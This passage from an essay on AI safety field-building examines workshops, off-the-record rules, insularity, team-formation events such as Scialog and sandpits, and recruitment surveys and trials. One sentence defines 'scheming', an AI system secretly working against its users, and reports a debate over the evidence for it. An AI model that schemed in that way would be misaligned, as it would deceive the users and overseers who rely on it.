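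Editors of a new publication venue also have to decide what the field covers. One reader asked the organisers whether they would accept papers that combined game theory with agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an agent is and how it should reason. They replied that they apply two tests, whether a topic is worth studying and whether another venue could review it substantially better. Almost all interpretability research fails the second test, since good journals already take it. The same reader complained that people use the word "agent" in many senses, and the organisers said they would love to publish a comparison of the definitions. A group that can't agree on its central term needs such a paper, though few established journals would have much use for it.

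The proceedings solve only part of the problem. Authors can publish the same paper elsewhere before or after, which makes the venue easy to try but probably makes a publication there count for less when a young academic applies for a job. The organisers said they might start a permanent journal if enough of the community took part. They wanted it to combine the strengths of academic journals and internet forums, with papers that authors could keep updating and reviewers who could nominate themselves.

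### What the off-the-record rule is for

ILIAD's organisers want more of the field's discussion to be published, while FAR.AI keeps most of what people say at its Alignment Workshops unpublished.

The guests at these workshops work for organisations with very different interests. The committee for the March 2026 meeting consisted of a Google DeepMind researcher, an academic, the head of a policy nonprofit and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave. *London Alignment Workshop* (2026) describes the meeting's aim as to understand the possible risks of artificial general intelligence better and explore ways to reduce them. The committee for the Seoul edition in July consisted of professors from KAIST in South Korea and Fudan University in China. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) lists speakers from Tsinghua University, OpenAI and South Korea's AI safety institute.

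Everything said at the venue or on the event's app is off the record by default. Participants can clearly agree to let others report a particular conversation, and speakers in the main room can put their talks on the record. Journalists may attend and walk around freely, but they must wear press badges and need consent to take photographs or record anything that isn't on the record. Only registered press and the organisers may conduct interviews for publication or write about the event for the news media. FAR.AI can remove people who break the rules or restrict their future participation.

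FAR.AI doesn't explain the default, but a likely reason is that many guests need permission to speak in public. A former OpenAI employee, quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts before release and commented mostly on how the work would look. A researcher can't get approval for each remark in a conversation, and without some protection would probably repeat what the company has already published. Officials have a similar problem, since a reporter may treat a passing thought as government policy. The rule lets such people discuss failed experiments, doubts and disagreements with their own employers.

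Asking questions in private can also be very useful to a newcomer. *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026), an account by a former physicist who attended the London meeting, describes asking many researchers why the field usually studies a model's activations (the values it computes for a particular input) instead of its weights, which stay fixed. Some defended the usual practice, and others saw drawbacks in both. The account reports this disagreement without naming anyone, so the rule still lets attendees pass on ideas.

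When researchers speak privately at a meeting, people who weren't there can't check who said what or challenge claims they never heard. If a well-known researcher admits privately that a popular method doesn't work, 200 guests may change their plans while a doctoral student elsewhere spends a year on it. Companies also benefit from the privacy, because their staff can express concern at a workshop without committing the company to anything. An organiser can reduce these problems by publishing a summary that everyone has agreed to. ILIAD's reviewer abstracts, which come out of a private discussion, do this on a small scale, and the Asilomar principles of 2017 did it on a larger one.

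### Who gets in

Admission affects what people will say at a meeting, and it also marks some of them as members of the field. The newcomer in London had come to AI safety through the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which accepts fewer than 1% of its applicants. Only about 15% of the fellows who applied to the workshop got in, around four people, which would mean that more than 20 were turned down.

Those who got in seem to have trusted each other more as a result. The newcomer had three or four arranged conversations a day and many unplanned ones, and thought senior people were willing to talk partly because everyone there had "passed a certain bar". The talks quickly taught the newcomer the field's terminology. Two people independently recommended the same researcher, who gave detailed criticism of the newcomer's project. On the first day, the newcomer went on LinkedIn and shared one of FAR.AI's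 posts about the workshop to show that the change of career was working. FAR.AI commented that it hoped to see the newcomer at future events.

An application process is fairer to strangers than a list of the organisers' friends, but it still favours people who already know the field. FAR.AI's form asked about applicants' experience, what they hoped to learn and whom they wanted to meet. Someone who follows the field can easily answer the last question, but a capable engineer who has never met an AI safety researcher might not know whom to name, even though this is the kind of person who would gain most from being introduced.

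Cost and selection keep out different people. ILIAD's free tickets and travel grants help only accepted applicants who couldn't otherwise afford to come. Even at the free, open conference in Oxford, a student from Nairobi who wanted to talk to people in the breaks would have needed a flight and somewhere to stay. An invitation-only event can also include a wider range of views than an open one. The organisers of The Curve choose people who disagree with each other, whereas a free event advertised on AI safety mailing lists may attract mostly people who already agree.

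### The charge of insularity

The features that help a group form a specialty can also cut it off from useful criticism. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (which gives great weight to the distant future) have merged into one "epistemic community" whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. They describe an imaginary student who joins a campus reading group, follows the online forums, takes a job at an AI company because of what she has read, and later realises that the same community is influencing how companies and governments think about AI.

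*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a warning by Ahmed and colleagues that close networks and shared jargon may lead to an intellectual monoculture, in which members test their ideas mainly on like-minded people. The community also relies heavily on trust and reputation, and a fairly small group has a large influence on policy. Ahmed and colleagues based their argument on forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and did not study conferences. It is therefore an inference that closed events make the problem worse, but a plausible one, since a retreat builds trust and shared vocabulary faster than a web forum does.

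Transformer, an AI publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, makes a similar complaint about the whole field. Many researchers live, work and socialise with each other in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, often with money from the same few donors. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough to become a member of the AI Alignment Forum, which also requires applicants to earn "significant trust" from existing members.

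Transformer gives examples of what may have gone wrong. Researchers in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle text, complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore the academic literature and rediscover known methods. Another group compares studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its users, with ape language experiments 50 years ago, when enthusiastic scientists read too much into their animals' behaviour. This group thinks scheming is a serious risk and wants better evidence for it. Neither example proves that closed events were responsible, but an outside specialist at the right workshop might have caught some of these mistakes early.

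People in the field defend their habits mainly by saying they save time. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and spoke at the London workshop, told Transformer that even the fastest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that "three months at the frontier is like three years" elsewhere. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting a team, said it was much easier to take on someone he knew than to vet a stranger. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at the usual conferences. One of their three main reasons was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

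Speed is a good reason to post results online before peer review is complete, but a weaker reason to keep a guest list narrow, since inviting a sceptical linguist to a two-day workshop delays nobody's research. Organisers can fairly answer that they already seek some outside views. FAR.AI holds most of its workshops next to the big machine learning conferences and invites people from outside AI safety circles, while ILIAD set up its proceedings partly to get academic criticism. The London newcomer, who knew hardly anyone, found the community friendlier than expected, though the experience of someone who got in may not reflect that of people who didn't.

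### The argument over IASEAI

Inviting outsiders is harder when people disagree about who the outsiders are. One simple definition counts any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find this definition appealing but point out that it conflicts with the way many people in the field use the term. Many reserve it for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. Researchers who study present harms such as discrimination, usually under the name of AI ethics, have their own conferences, FAccT and AIES.

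IASEAI has both "safe" and "ethical" in its name and tries to attract people from both AI safety and AI ethics. Soon after its first conference, in Paris in 2025, an AI safety field-builder criticised it, arguing that an event meant to bridge communities needed a wider range of guests and more help for them to meet. The critic proposed an event for policymakers and people from AI safety, ethics and security. It would probably have excluded AI company staff who did not work in one of those three areas, on the grounds that company lobbyists would take up the policymakers' time and could easily reach them elsewhere. Experienced organisers objected to parts of the plan, and the critic stopped endorsing it in that form.

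FAR.AI is more welcoming to companies. One of its speakers in Seoul was Noam Brown of OpenAI, who is best known for making AI systems better at reasoning, not for safety research. Either policy can be reasonable, because a meeting on regulating AI companies may go better without them, while one on making their models safer needs the people who build them.

A shared conference may not be enough to get technical AI safety researchers and other specialists working together. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through IASEAI's 2026 conference because it attracts both groups. Most respondents agreed that studies of how AI affects people are valuable, but the technical researchers tended to value them less than the others and worked across disciplines less often. People who volunteer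 for a survey on this subject are probably more interested in it than most of their colleagues, so the real difference could be larger.

### Growing without losing the intimacy

The Resilience Alliance faced both sides of this problem. Parker and Hackett found that the close bonds behind its creative work also made scepticism from other scientists more likely and harder to manage. The group still had to convince people who hadn't been at the island retreats where its members developed their theory. Parker and Hackett don't present the retreats as a mistake, because the same bonds had carried the group through its early years.

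As the Alliance succeeded, it needed more members, and more varied ones, to spread its ideas, but each addition threatened the closeness that had made the meetings work. Parker (2025) continued the research into a fifteen-year ethnography that covers the group's end. *Collapse* (Parker, 2025) describes the Alliance's last three retreats, where members tried to turn a circle of friends into a formal organisation while keeping their old customs. They split over what to do next, found it increasingly difficult to make decisions together, and chose to disband and reorganise. By then the leaders had asked Parker for advice based on the research, and it influenced what they decided.

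AI safety events are growing too. The Alignment Workshops have more than doubled in size since 2023 and now draw far more people than anyone can get to know in two days. To keep some intimacy, organisers can run small retreats alongside the large meetings, but if they invite the same 30 people every year, those people will become an inner circle. Synthesis centres can partly avoid this because each of their working groups meets for a fixed period to work on one problem, so a centre can choose different people for the next group.

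## How events start projects and organisations

A working group at a synthesis centre arrives with its project already chosen. At most other events, people who might start something still need a partner, money, a problem worth working on or a push to begin.

Co-founders are harder to find than co-authors because both people have to be ready to leave their current work at about the same time. One attendee at EAGxAustin in 2024 heard about an AI governance project that needed a co-founder, and applied. The attendee told CEA they would have been very unlikely to hear of the role otherwise.

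Some organisers plan their guest lists around meetings with funders. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for science, held a retreat for 80 people in 2024. Jaeger and Rodriques (2024) explain in *The FutureHouse Guide for Retreats and Conferences* that they first signed up a few renowned scientists, used those names to attract philanthropists, and then used the philanthropists to attract more scientists. The guide lists fundraising among the most common purposes of a retreat.

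A funder can also choose a problem and invite people to form teams to work on it. These events usually end with each team presenting its plan to everyone else. It is awkward to drop a project soon after announcing it to colleagues, but teams usually receive a grant as well, and researchers have not separated the effects of the announcement and the grant on whether teams continue.

### Scialog: a team by Sunday morning

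The Research Corporation for Science Advancement (RCSA), an American foundation that supports early-career physical scientists, has combined several of these routes in its Scialog conferences since 2010. Each conference brings together about 50 early-career researchers and about ten senior scientists for three days. According to RCSA's *What to Expect at Scialog*, the early-career researchers spend most of their time in discussion groups of about ten, or in "mini" groups of two or three people who have not met before. An algorithm assigns them to both kinds of group.

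On Saturday afternoon, participants choose their own teams of two or three, but they cannot team up with previous collaborators. Each team writes a two-page proposal for a year of seed money, submits it by 6:30 on Sunday morning and presents it later that morning. Programme officers from several foundations usually attend. At a 2015 meeting for biologists and physical scientists in the Arizona desert, teams worked through the night, according to the Moore Foundation (2015), and each winning researcher received $56,250.

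The grants are a large part of the cost. RCSA's *Summary of 2025 Awards* (2026) lists 92 awards of $60,000 each in direct costs. The total came to $6.1 million, and partner philanthropies paid 70% of it. RCSA announced 35 winning teams from the five meetings behind those awards, an average of about $175,000 per team and $1.2 million per meeting. An AI safety organiser copying Scialog on this scale would need a funder willing to set aside that much before anyone had written a proposal.

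RCSA also records who sat in which group and who applied together. In *Catalyzing collaborations*, Emma Zajdela and colleagues at Northwestern University and RCSA used these records from four meetings between 2015 and 2018 to measure how much each pair of participants interacted. They gave more weight to time in small groups, where each person gets to speak for longer. Pairs who later submitted a proposal together had interacted 63% more than other pairs, equivalent to about 15 extra minutes in a group of four.

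To test whether the algorithm had simply put well-suited people together, Zajdela and her colleagues looked at other schedules it had produced for one conference. They took 2,500 that scored almost as well as the real one, any of which the organisers could have picked, and calculated how much the eventual partners would have interacted under each. The real schedule gave them more interaction than over 99% of the alternatives, and the few exceptions all kept the same small groups. Among people who had not known each other, the odds of teaming up were almost nine times as high for pairs who shared a small group (0.15) as for pairs who could have shared one but didn't (0.017).

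This is far larger than the 75% increase at Harvard, but the two figures measure different things. Nearly everyone at a Scialog joins a team, and they have about a day to find partners. If 51 people all form teams of three, each has two partners out of a possible 50, so 4% of pairs will team up however the organisers arrange the groups. The rates at the four meetings were between 3.5% and 6.3%. The small groups strongly influenced who worked with whom, but the money and the deadline probably explain why so many teams formed.

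As at Harvard, there was no sign that the extra contact led to better proposals. Funders accepted 25 of the 109 proposals at the four meetings, and neither interaction nor prior acquaintance significantly affected which ones they chose.

Zajdela and Nicholas Landry later studied trios from the same conferences in *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation*. Only 52 of about 114,000 possible trios formed. In their model, half an hour together in a group of three multiplied a trio's odds of teaming up by 22, compared with 2.4 for the same amount of contact between only two of the three. An organiser who wants teams of three should probably seat three people together instead of relying on them to introduce one another, although Zajdela and Landry did not repeat the test with alternative schedules.

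The pandemic forced RCSA to hold some Scialogs online. RCSA (2025) reports that a study of five virtual and four in-person meetings found assigned groups had a similar effect on team formation in both formats. About 80% of online participants submitted a proposal, compared with 88% in person, though online teams had a week to write their proposals instead of a night, which may have helped them. The virtual meetings were only about half as effective at building a community, and RCSA has gone back to meeting in person. These records are still better evidence about online meetings than attendees' opinions are, and they suggest that strangers can form teams online if someone assigns them to small groups and offers them money.

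### Sandpits and Ideas Labs

Sandpits last longer than Scialogs and start from a problem that the funder has chosen. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), Britain's main public funder in those subjects, held the first sandpit, on how blood vessels grow, in Dundee in December 2003. People apply individually and do not need to know the subject already.

EPSRC's *Sandpits* describes the current format. For five days, 20 to 30 participants live alongside a director, a team of mentors and people who know the problem at first hand, such as officials or charity workers. Participants must stay for the whole event. They agree on what the problem is and what their terms mean, form groups around ideas, and then pitch and rework those ideas several times. Lighter activities can include building structures out of pebbles and learning a musical instrument for an evening. The director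 and mentors can't receive any of the research money, so they can act as referees. At the end, they recommend projects to EPSRC, which might be one large project or several small ones.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) adopted the format in 2009 and called it an Ideas Lab because staff thought "sandpit" would not mean much to Americans. *The Ideas Lab Concept, Assembling the Tree of Life, and AVAToL* (Collins, Kearney and Maddison, 2013) describes a lab in August 2011 on reconstructing the evolutionary tree of all life. NSF invited 25 of the 72 applicants, including computer scientists and graphic artists as well as biologists. An organisational psychologist helped to pick people who had no fixed agenda and would work well in a group. At the end, NSF selected teams, which had two months to write full proposals. Awards can be much larger than at a Scialog. For another Ideas Lab, NSF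 expected to make up to three awards and allowed budgets of up to $1 million each.

Much of the published praise for sandpits comes from people who ran them or took part. EPSRC's brochure *Welcome to the IDEAS Factory* (2021) presents about a dozen projects. One team met at a sandpit on gun crime in September 2005 and within a year had filed a patent on using microwaves to detect concealed guns. Another team developed sensors to monitor the health of psychiatric patients at home. Two of its members, Christopher James and Sally Brailsford, worked at the same university but had not known of each other's research. Their case illustrates how the difficulty of finding partners can keep suitable researchers apart, but EPSRC chose these cases to promote the programme. The brochure also quotes a review panel that found a "universally positive impact" on those who attended, which is hard to believe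 of any programme. In the United States, Collins and colleagues report that many NSF programme officers felt the labs had produced risky ideas that ordinary review might not have funded.

Hawk, Murphy and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention to enhance collaboration*, tested the format more rigorously. They selected 95 early-career medical researchers and randomly assigned 47 to attend a five-day lab in 2017 or 2018 and 48 to carry on as usual. One lab was about opioid misuse and the other about helping people keep up healthier habits.

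The labs succeeded in the short term. Participants formed 12 teams, seven of which applied for and received pilot money, and 85% of those who answered the question at the end said they would recommend a lab to a colleague.

Hawk and colleagues tracked researchers for up to 21 months after the labs and found that their number of co-authors grew about equally whether they had attended or were in the control group. Attendees reported submitting more grant applications only when the researchers counted missing answers as zero, which lowered the control group's figures more because more of its members had dropped out. Among people who answered every survey, the difference was not statistically significant. Participants' ratings of the labs also fell over the following year.

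This result has several possible explanations. The trial was too small to detect a modest effect, and new teams from different disciplines may need more than 21 months to publish. The pilot grants were at most $4,000, so the trial can't rule out that a sandpit with full research grants has lasting effects. Bias against the format is an unlikely explanation, since one of the authors works for KnowInnovation, which helped EPSRC develop sandpits and ran these labs. Hawk and colleagues think the most straightforward explanation is that the labs did not keep the new collaborations going, and suggest giving teams more support afterwards. The trial gives retreat organisers a strong reason not to count every team that exists on the last day as a lasting collaboration.

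### What attendees tell CEA

The evidence for projects that began at AI safety events is mostly anecdotal. CEA surveys attendees three to four months after every EA Global and EAGx to ask about concrete results, and roughly 5 to 10% respond. It publishes some of their stories anonymously, with permission.

The stories from 2024 vary. At EA Global in the San Francisco Bay Area, an assistant professor of law met a state legislator, and by the time of the survey they were working on a bill about liability for harm from AI. The same professor met someone from an AI policy think tank in Washington and later joined its board. In London, someone building a team for an AI governance event found another member. AI safety organisers who met in Austin later held a larger meeting that year, and a group in Utrecht launched an entrepreneurship initiative.

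Some attendees also estimated what would have happened without the event. One attendee in London met a donor who then gave about $35,000 to the attendee's organisation, which works on farmed animals. The attendee estimated a 5% chance that they would have met the donor otherwise. If that is right, the conference deserves nearly all the credit for the introduction. However, the donor might have given the same money to another charity instead, and the attendee could not tell whether that was so.

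### How The Curve began

Running one conference, Manifest 2024, led Rachel to start another, The Curve. She had earlier started an effective altruism group at her university, then interned running retreats and helped with the Future Forum conference. After that she tried studying AI safety, decided that she did not want to do research, and worked in web development for a while. Asya, who works on capacity-building grants at Coefficient Giving, included Rachel's story in an essay arguing that more people should do capacity-building work.

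If this account is right, the earlier events mattered mainly because they gave her practice. Someone who has already found a new venue at short notice is better prepared to start a conference of her own. Retreats can therefore help start organisations by training their organisers, an effect that a survey of attendees would miss.

The account is second-hand, though. Asya asked Rachel how she came to her present work, then published a lightly edited summary written by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Coefficient Giving also funds The Curve. Asya chose people whose work she considered important, so people who helped at two retreats and then left the field could not have been included. The new organisation also runs conferences, so its value to AI safety depends on what guests at The Curve go on to do.

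### How far to trust success stories

People remember and retell the conversations that led to a company or a bill, and soon forget those that led nowhere. A low response rate makes it even harder to estimate a conference's effect from a survey. Suppose 1,000 people attend, 70 answer the survey, and seven of them report a new project. If the other 930 are like those who answered, the conference led to about 100 projects. If people mostly answer when they have something to report, the total could be as low as seven. An organiser can't tell from the survey alone which is closer to the truth, and both figures may include projects that would have started anyway.

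The survey's timing makes the stories harder to interpret. Three or four months after an event, a bill is still a draft and a new initiative may consist of a name and a shared document. CEA's stories include some projects that will later fail, but leave out any organisation that two attendees start a year after the event.

Success stories are therefore a poor guide to what a typical attendee gets from an event. But the successes could account for most of the value of events, because one good organisation may do more for a field than hundreds of conversations. If one event in ten led to an important organisation that would not otherwise exist, the ten together could be well worth the money, but evaluators of the other nine would find nothing comparable.

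Judging a series of events together is fairer than judging each one alone, but luck still affects the results. If each event has a one in ten chance of starting an organisation, a funder who pays for ten events has a 35% chance (0.9 to the power of ten) of seeing none. Another funder could pay for ten equally good events, see two organisations start, and conclude that its organisers ran better events.

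## How workshops and retreats recruit people early in their careers

A student who reads about AI risk online may find the arguments convincing and still plan to go into finance, because she has never met anyone who works on AI safety for a living. At a retreat she can spend several days with people who do, and ask what their jobs are like and how they got them. She also meets other students considering the same move, which makes the choice seem less eccentric. A professional who is impressed with her may personally invite her to a course or internship.

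Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, proposes roughly this mechanism in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). She speculates that in-person events lead people who had engaged with the subject in a detached way, mostly online, to take a career change seriously. She also thinks even an ordinary retreat can change somebody's plans, whereas most people who write blogs or make videos reach a small audience.

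Bergal's broader argument is that someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to work on AI safety for life almost doubles what she could have contributed alone. This depends on how good her own work would have been and how easily people can be persuaded. It also assumes that the friend would otherwise have done something less useful.

### From a retreat to a job

Max Nadeau, one of the people Bergal asked about their careers, had believed since high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime, but he did not know that anyone was working on making it safe. At Harvard he met people doing this work. One taught him practical machine learning, and another put him in touch with the organisers of Impact Generator, a series of small workshops held in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2022.

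They later invited him to one. There he talked to Tao Lin, who offered him a teaching assistant post at a machine learning bootcamp run by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Nadeau had three weeks to learn the material. He had expected to be in the Bay Area for three days but stayed for six weeks. The teaching led to an internship at Redwood, for which he took a semester off. During the internship he got to know Ajeya Cotra, who had offered him a job by the time he graduated. He now works on technical AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving.

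Nadeau called the workshop "extremely random" and said it had greatly accelerated his career. He also gave a lot of credit to the Harvard community, without which he might never have heard of the workshop. If the student group, the workshop and the bootcamp were all necessary, the organizers of each can truthfully say that Nadeau would not have his job without it, and a funder who adds up these claims will count one career three times.

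Seven of the nine people in Bergal's essay mention a retreat, workshop or similar event. Adam Kaufman met Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, at a retreat for Harvard and MIT student groups, and thinks a conversation in a hot tub probably got him his current job at Redwood. Ryan Kidd flew from Australia to Icecone, a 2022 workshop on AI risk in Berkeley, where he met researchers, funders and several future colleagues. He now directs MATS, a large research mentorship programme, and ranks Icecone third among his influences, after his university's effective altruism group and a book. Aric Floyd, who now presents videos about AI, was struck by how much Icecone's organisers spent on each guest, and took it as a sign that "it is actually worth it for you specifically" to think about the problem.

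Bergal admits that she cherry-picked these stories to some extent, and two of the nine people work for her employer. *My First AI Safety Workshop*, a newcomer's account that no funder chose as an example, may describe a more ordinary result. Over coffee, a researcher showed the newcomer a paper she was working on and suggested getting in touch later about a possible collaboration.

### A weekend for students

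The Global Challenges Project ran some of the best-known student workshops. For 2025 it planned six three-day workshops in Boston, Oxford and Berkeley on AI safety and biosecurity (the prevention of dangerous pandemics). *AI Safety and Biosecurity Workshop* gives a typical attendance of 20 to 35. A $35 ticket covered meals and accommodation, and students who could not otherwise come could ask for help with travel. Donors such as Open Philanthropy made that price possible. Open Philanthropy granted $496,000 for the workshops, according to *Global Challenges Project General Support November 2024* (2024).

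Applicants had to be at least 18 and fill in a form that took 15 to 30 minutes. The organisers wanted people who had already shown some interest in these problems, but applicants did not have to be sure that they were the most important ones. *Advice for Applying to Our Workshops* recommends reading introductory material first. The organisers tried to choose those who would gain most at their present stage, and told everyone else that a rejection was no reason to give up on the subject. They gave everyone they accepted further reading, so that people from different fields, such as biology and computer science, could arrive knowing the same basics.

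The programme combined introductions to both subjects with career advice and talks by professionals. A student at Williams College who attended in January 2024 recommended the workshop in *Apply for Global Challenges Project's fall workshop in Boston by Sep 8*. At that workshop, four experts presented their research and stayed for hours to chat.

*Workshop Schedule*, the timetable for a similar residential weekend on AI safety, shows how organisers divide the time. Participants arrive by coach on Friday, play games in the evenings and leave on Monday morning. Saturday and Sunday include three hours of talks and questions with well-known guests, three hours of small-group discussion with other guests, and three and a half hours of one-to-one conversations. The guests come from several funders and from organisations such as FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute. Three of the five guests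 in one session are from the funder Coefficient Giving. A student can meet people who may later read her grant application, which is useful to her but could also make her reluctant to express doubts.

Other organisers ask participants to do more of the work. BlueDot Impact, which mainly teaches online courses, brought 24 people to Lighthaven for four days from 31 August 2026. According to *Context Week*, they read primary sources, debated assigned positions, and drafted memos on their career plans and received feedback on them. Some already worked in AI safety.

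Participants' next steps after a weekend workshop depend on whether there is a programme to apply to. This is one reason Kairos, an organisation started in mid-2024 to bring more people into AI safety, took over the Global Challenges Project when the project's leaders left for other jobs. Kairos already supported university groups and ran SPAR, in which participants do research remotely under a mentor. Topaz, who announced the takeover, expected the three programmes to send participants to one another. A student might hear about a Global Challenges Project workshop from her university group, attend it, and then apply to SPAR. Topaz also saw the workshops as a way into AI safety for people who are not technical researchers.

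The workshops resumed in 2026. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed one in Oxford for 19–22 June, with a short interview for some applicants. Kairos had three staff in January 2026, but later that year it announced that it had raised $50 million and was hiring for ten roles.

The organisers' two aims, helping students form their own views and motivating them to contribute, can conflict. The Global Challenges Project advertised its workshops as helping students decide where they stand on these risks, and Topaz described them as a place to think critically. But as evidence of success, Topaz cited a strong record of motivating talented people to contribute, though the announcement gave no figures. If a student thinks hard about AI risk and decides to become a doctor, the workshop has achieved the first aim but not the second.

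### What influenced 329 careers

Most of the numerical evidence on recruitment comes from two surveys that Coefficient Giving ran in 2020 and 2023 to evaluate its own grants and decide how much capacity-building was worth. Each time, it asked a few hundred people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had influenced their careers. The respondents included staff of AI companies and of technical and policy organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers.

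In one section of the survey, respondents listed the four influences they considered most important. They answered without a list of options, so they could name anything, including a partner or simple curiosity. In 2023, 60% of the 329 respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding.

| Influence | Respondents naming it in their top four | Share |
|---|---|---|
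| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours (career advice) | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global or EAGx | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Global Challenges Project | 7 | 2% |
| ESPR (a summer programme) | 7 | 2% |
| Redwood's bootcamps | 7 | 2% |

University groups meet for months or years, so it is unsurprising that more people name them than any weekend event. Far fewer people attend a workshop than join a student group or go to EA Global, so the low figures for workshops don't mean that a workshop has little effect on each participant. Comparing them would require knowing how many people were exposed to each. The first row may also include some influence from retreats, since university groups often organise their own.

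Bergal lists several reasons for caution. Her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through the organisations whose influence it was trying to measure. Respondents who knew a funder was asking may have thought first of the things it funded. The answers mostly concern events between 2020 and 2022, when more people came to AI safety through effective altruism than do now.

The survey also left out people the same programmes had failed to recruit. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 students who attended workshops end up working in AI safety, as do 40 out of 1,000 similar students who did not attend. The workshops have added ten people to the field, but all 50 attendees could honestly name a workshop as a major influence when surveyed.

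Some recruits think they would have entered the field anyway. Julian Hazell, who works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that a career grant and a fellowship had been very important, but mainly because they made Hazell useful much sooner. Catherine Brewer, another grantmaker there, guessed that knowing people in Oxford who took AI safety seriously had saved about six months. Many people in this field expect the most important decisions about AI to be made within a few years, so six months matters much more to them than it would over a forty-year career.

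Interest in AI safety would have grown even without retreats, because AI improved so quickly. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* attributes part of the field's growth to the surge of interest that followed advanced language models, but argues that the field would have grown much less without active recruitment. Its evidence includes the 60% figure, to which 80,000 Hours itself contributed a good deal. The survey is reasonable evidence that these programmes reached many of the people now in the field, but it can't show how many of them wouldn't have joined otherwise.

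### A randomised trial among economists

A committee of the American Economic Association tested its workshop for early-career researchers in a way that AI safety workshops have not been tested. Women were leaving academic economics at each stage between the doctorate and tenure (a permanent post), and the committee suspected that too few of them had mentors and professional networks. In 2004 it started CeMENT, a two-day workshop for female assistant professors, held alongside the Association's annual meeting.

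*Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (Blau, Currie and colleagues, 2010) describes the format of a mentoring workshop for female economists. Each participant sent round a paper or grant proposal in advance. Groups of four or five women in similar areas, with one or two senior economists, then spent about an hour on each person's work. Between these sessions, the mentors held panels on subjects such as publishing, grants and how tenure decisions work.

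More than 80 women applied for each workshop. The organisers removed unsuitable applications, sorted the rest by research area and chose participants at random within each area, taking perhaps five out of eight. The women who lost the draw formed the comparison group.

Participants rated the workshops' helpfulness at an average of 6.63 out of 7, but one year later they had done little better than the comparison group, which is unsurprising because papers take so long to publish. After five years, participants in the first group had about 2.7 more publications than the comparison group and were 20 percentage points more likely to have published in a leading journal, after adjusting for earlier publications and employer. However, the first group included only 79 women. In 2006, every applicant from a top-ten department won a place by chance, so that year's results depend more on statistical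 adjustment.

*Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) followed 365 women from all six randomised workshops for up to fourteen years. Of the women who lost the draw, 42 applied again and 28 of them got in. Comparing everyone who attended with everyone who didn't would therefore have undone the randomisation, so Ginther and colleagues used the original draw to estimate the effect of attending.

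Ginther and colleagues estimate that the workshop raised a woman's chance of having a tenured or tenure-track job by 11 percentage points, in a sample where 74% had one. It raised her chance of having tenure at one of the world's top 50 economics departments by 9.3 points, where the sample average was 12.6%. But it lowered her chance of having tenure at an unranked institution by 12 points, and had no significant effect on whether she had tenure anywhere. The workshop seems to have helped some women get better posts and others stay in academia. The evidence is not overwhelming, since the first estimate is only just significant and the researchers tested nine career outcomes.

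Participants also published about 1.6 more papers before the tenure decision, which explains only part of their success at top-50 departments. Contacts and advice may account for the rest. *Does Mentoring Increase the Collaboration Networks of Female Economists?* (Ginther and Na, 2021) found that participants gained three extra co-authors before tenure. Participants still published more after the study adjusted for this, which suggests that the advice they received mattered too. However, the workshop was partly responsible for the extra co-authors, so the adjustment can't cleanly separate the effect of contacts from that of advice.

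CeMENT is the best evidence that a two-day meeting can affect a career for years. It also suggests that the trial of five-day medical research labs by Hawk and colleagues, which found no lasting benefit, may have stopped too early at 21 months. But CeMENT is weaker evidence about recruitment, such as of undergraduates choosing between AI safety and finance, because its participants had finished their doctorates about three years earlier and over 90% already intended to stay in academia. Top departments also have a limited number of tenured posts, so some participants may have taken posts that would otherwise have gone to other economists.

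An organiser of student workshops could copy the design by rejecting unsuitable applicants and choosing among the rest by lottery. If 10% of applicants would enter the field anyway and attending raised this to 20%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 200 people admitted and 200 turned away. Six workshops a year with 30 people each would admit 180, so a trial would be possible within a year or two. The organiser would have to turn away some promising students at random, but organisers of popular workshops already turn some away.

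### Objections to recruiting students this way

Several of the people in Bergal's essay interrupted their education soon after meeting the AI safety community. Nadeau, Kaufman and Rachel Weinberg, the founder of The Curve, took time off from university, and Marius Hobbhahn paused his doctorate. All four did well. But if things go badly, a student who took time off on the advice of people she met over a weekend has lost a semester and perhaps her place on another path.

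One commenter on Bergal's essay reported meeting dozens of people who felt pressured to work on AI regardless of their skills and background, including people with long experience in other worthwhile work. Someone replied, agreeing that some people should not switch but arguing that many capable people stay away because they underrate themselves. The same person said that Kairos had tried to word its decision emails to steer some applicants towards other options without discouraging those who might take a rejection too hard.

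This risk seems greater at a retreat than in a weekly reading group, because the student is away from friends who might disagree, and most of the professionals she meets have chosen the career she is considering. Organisers can reduce it by inviting someone who left the field and by suggesting steps that are easy to reverse. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, got similar advice in a call with 80,000 Hours: he could try AI safety without being confident that he wanted to do it for the rest of his life. He did three internships in a year, found one useless in terms of impact, and learned that he had realistic job options.

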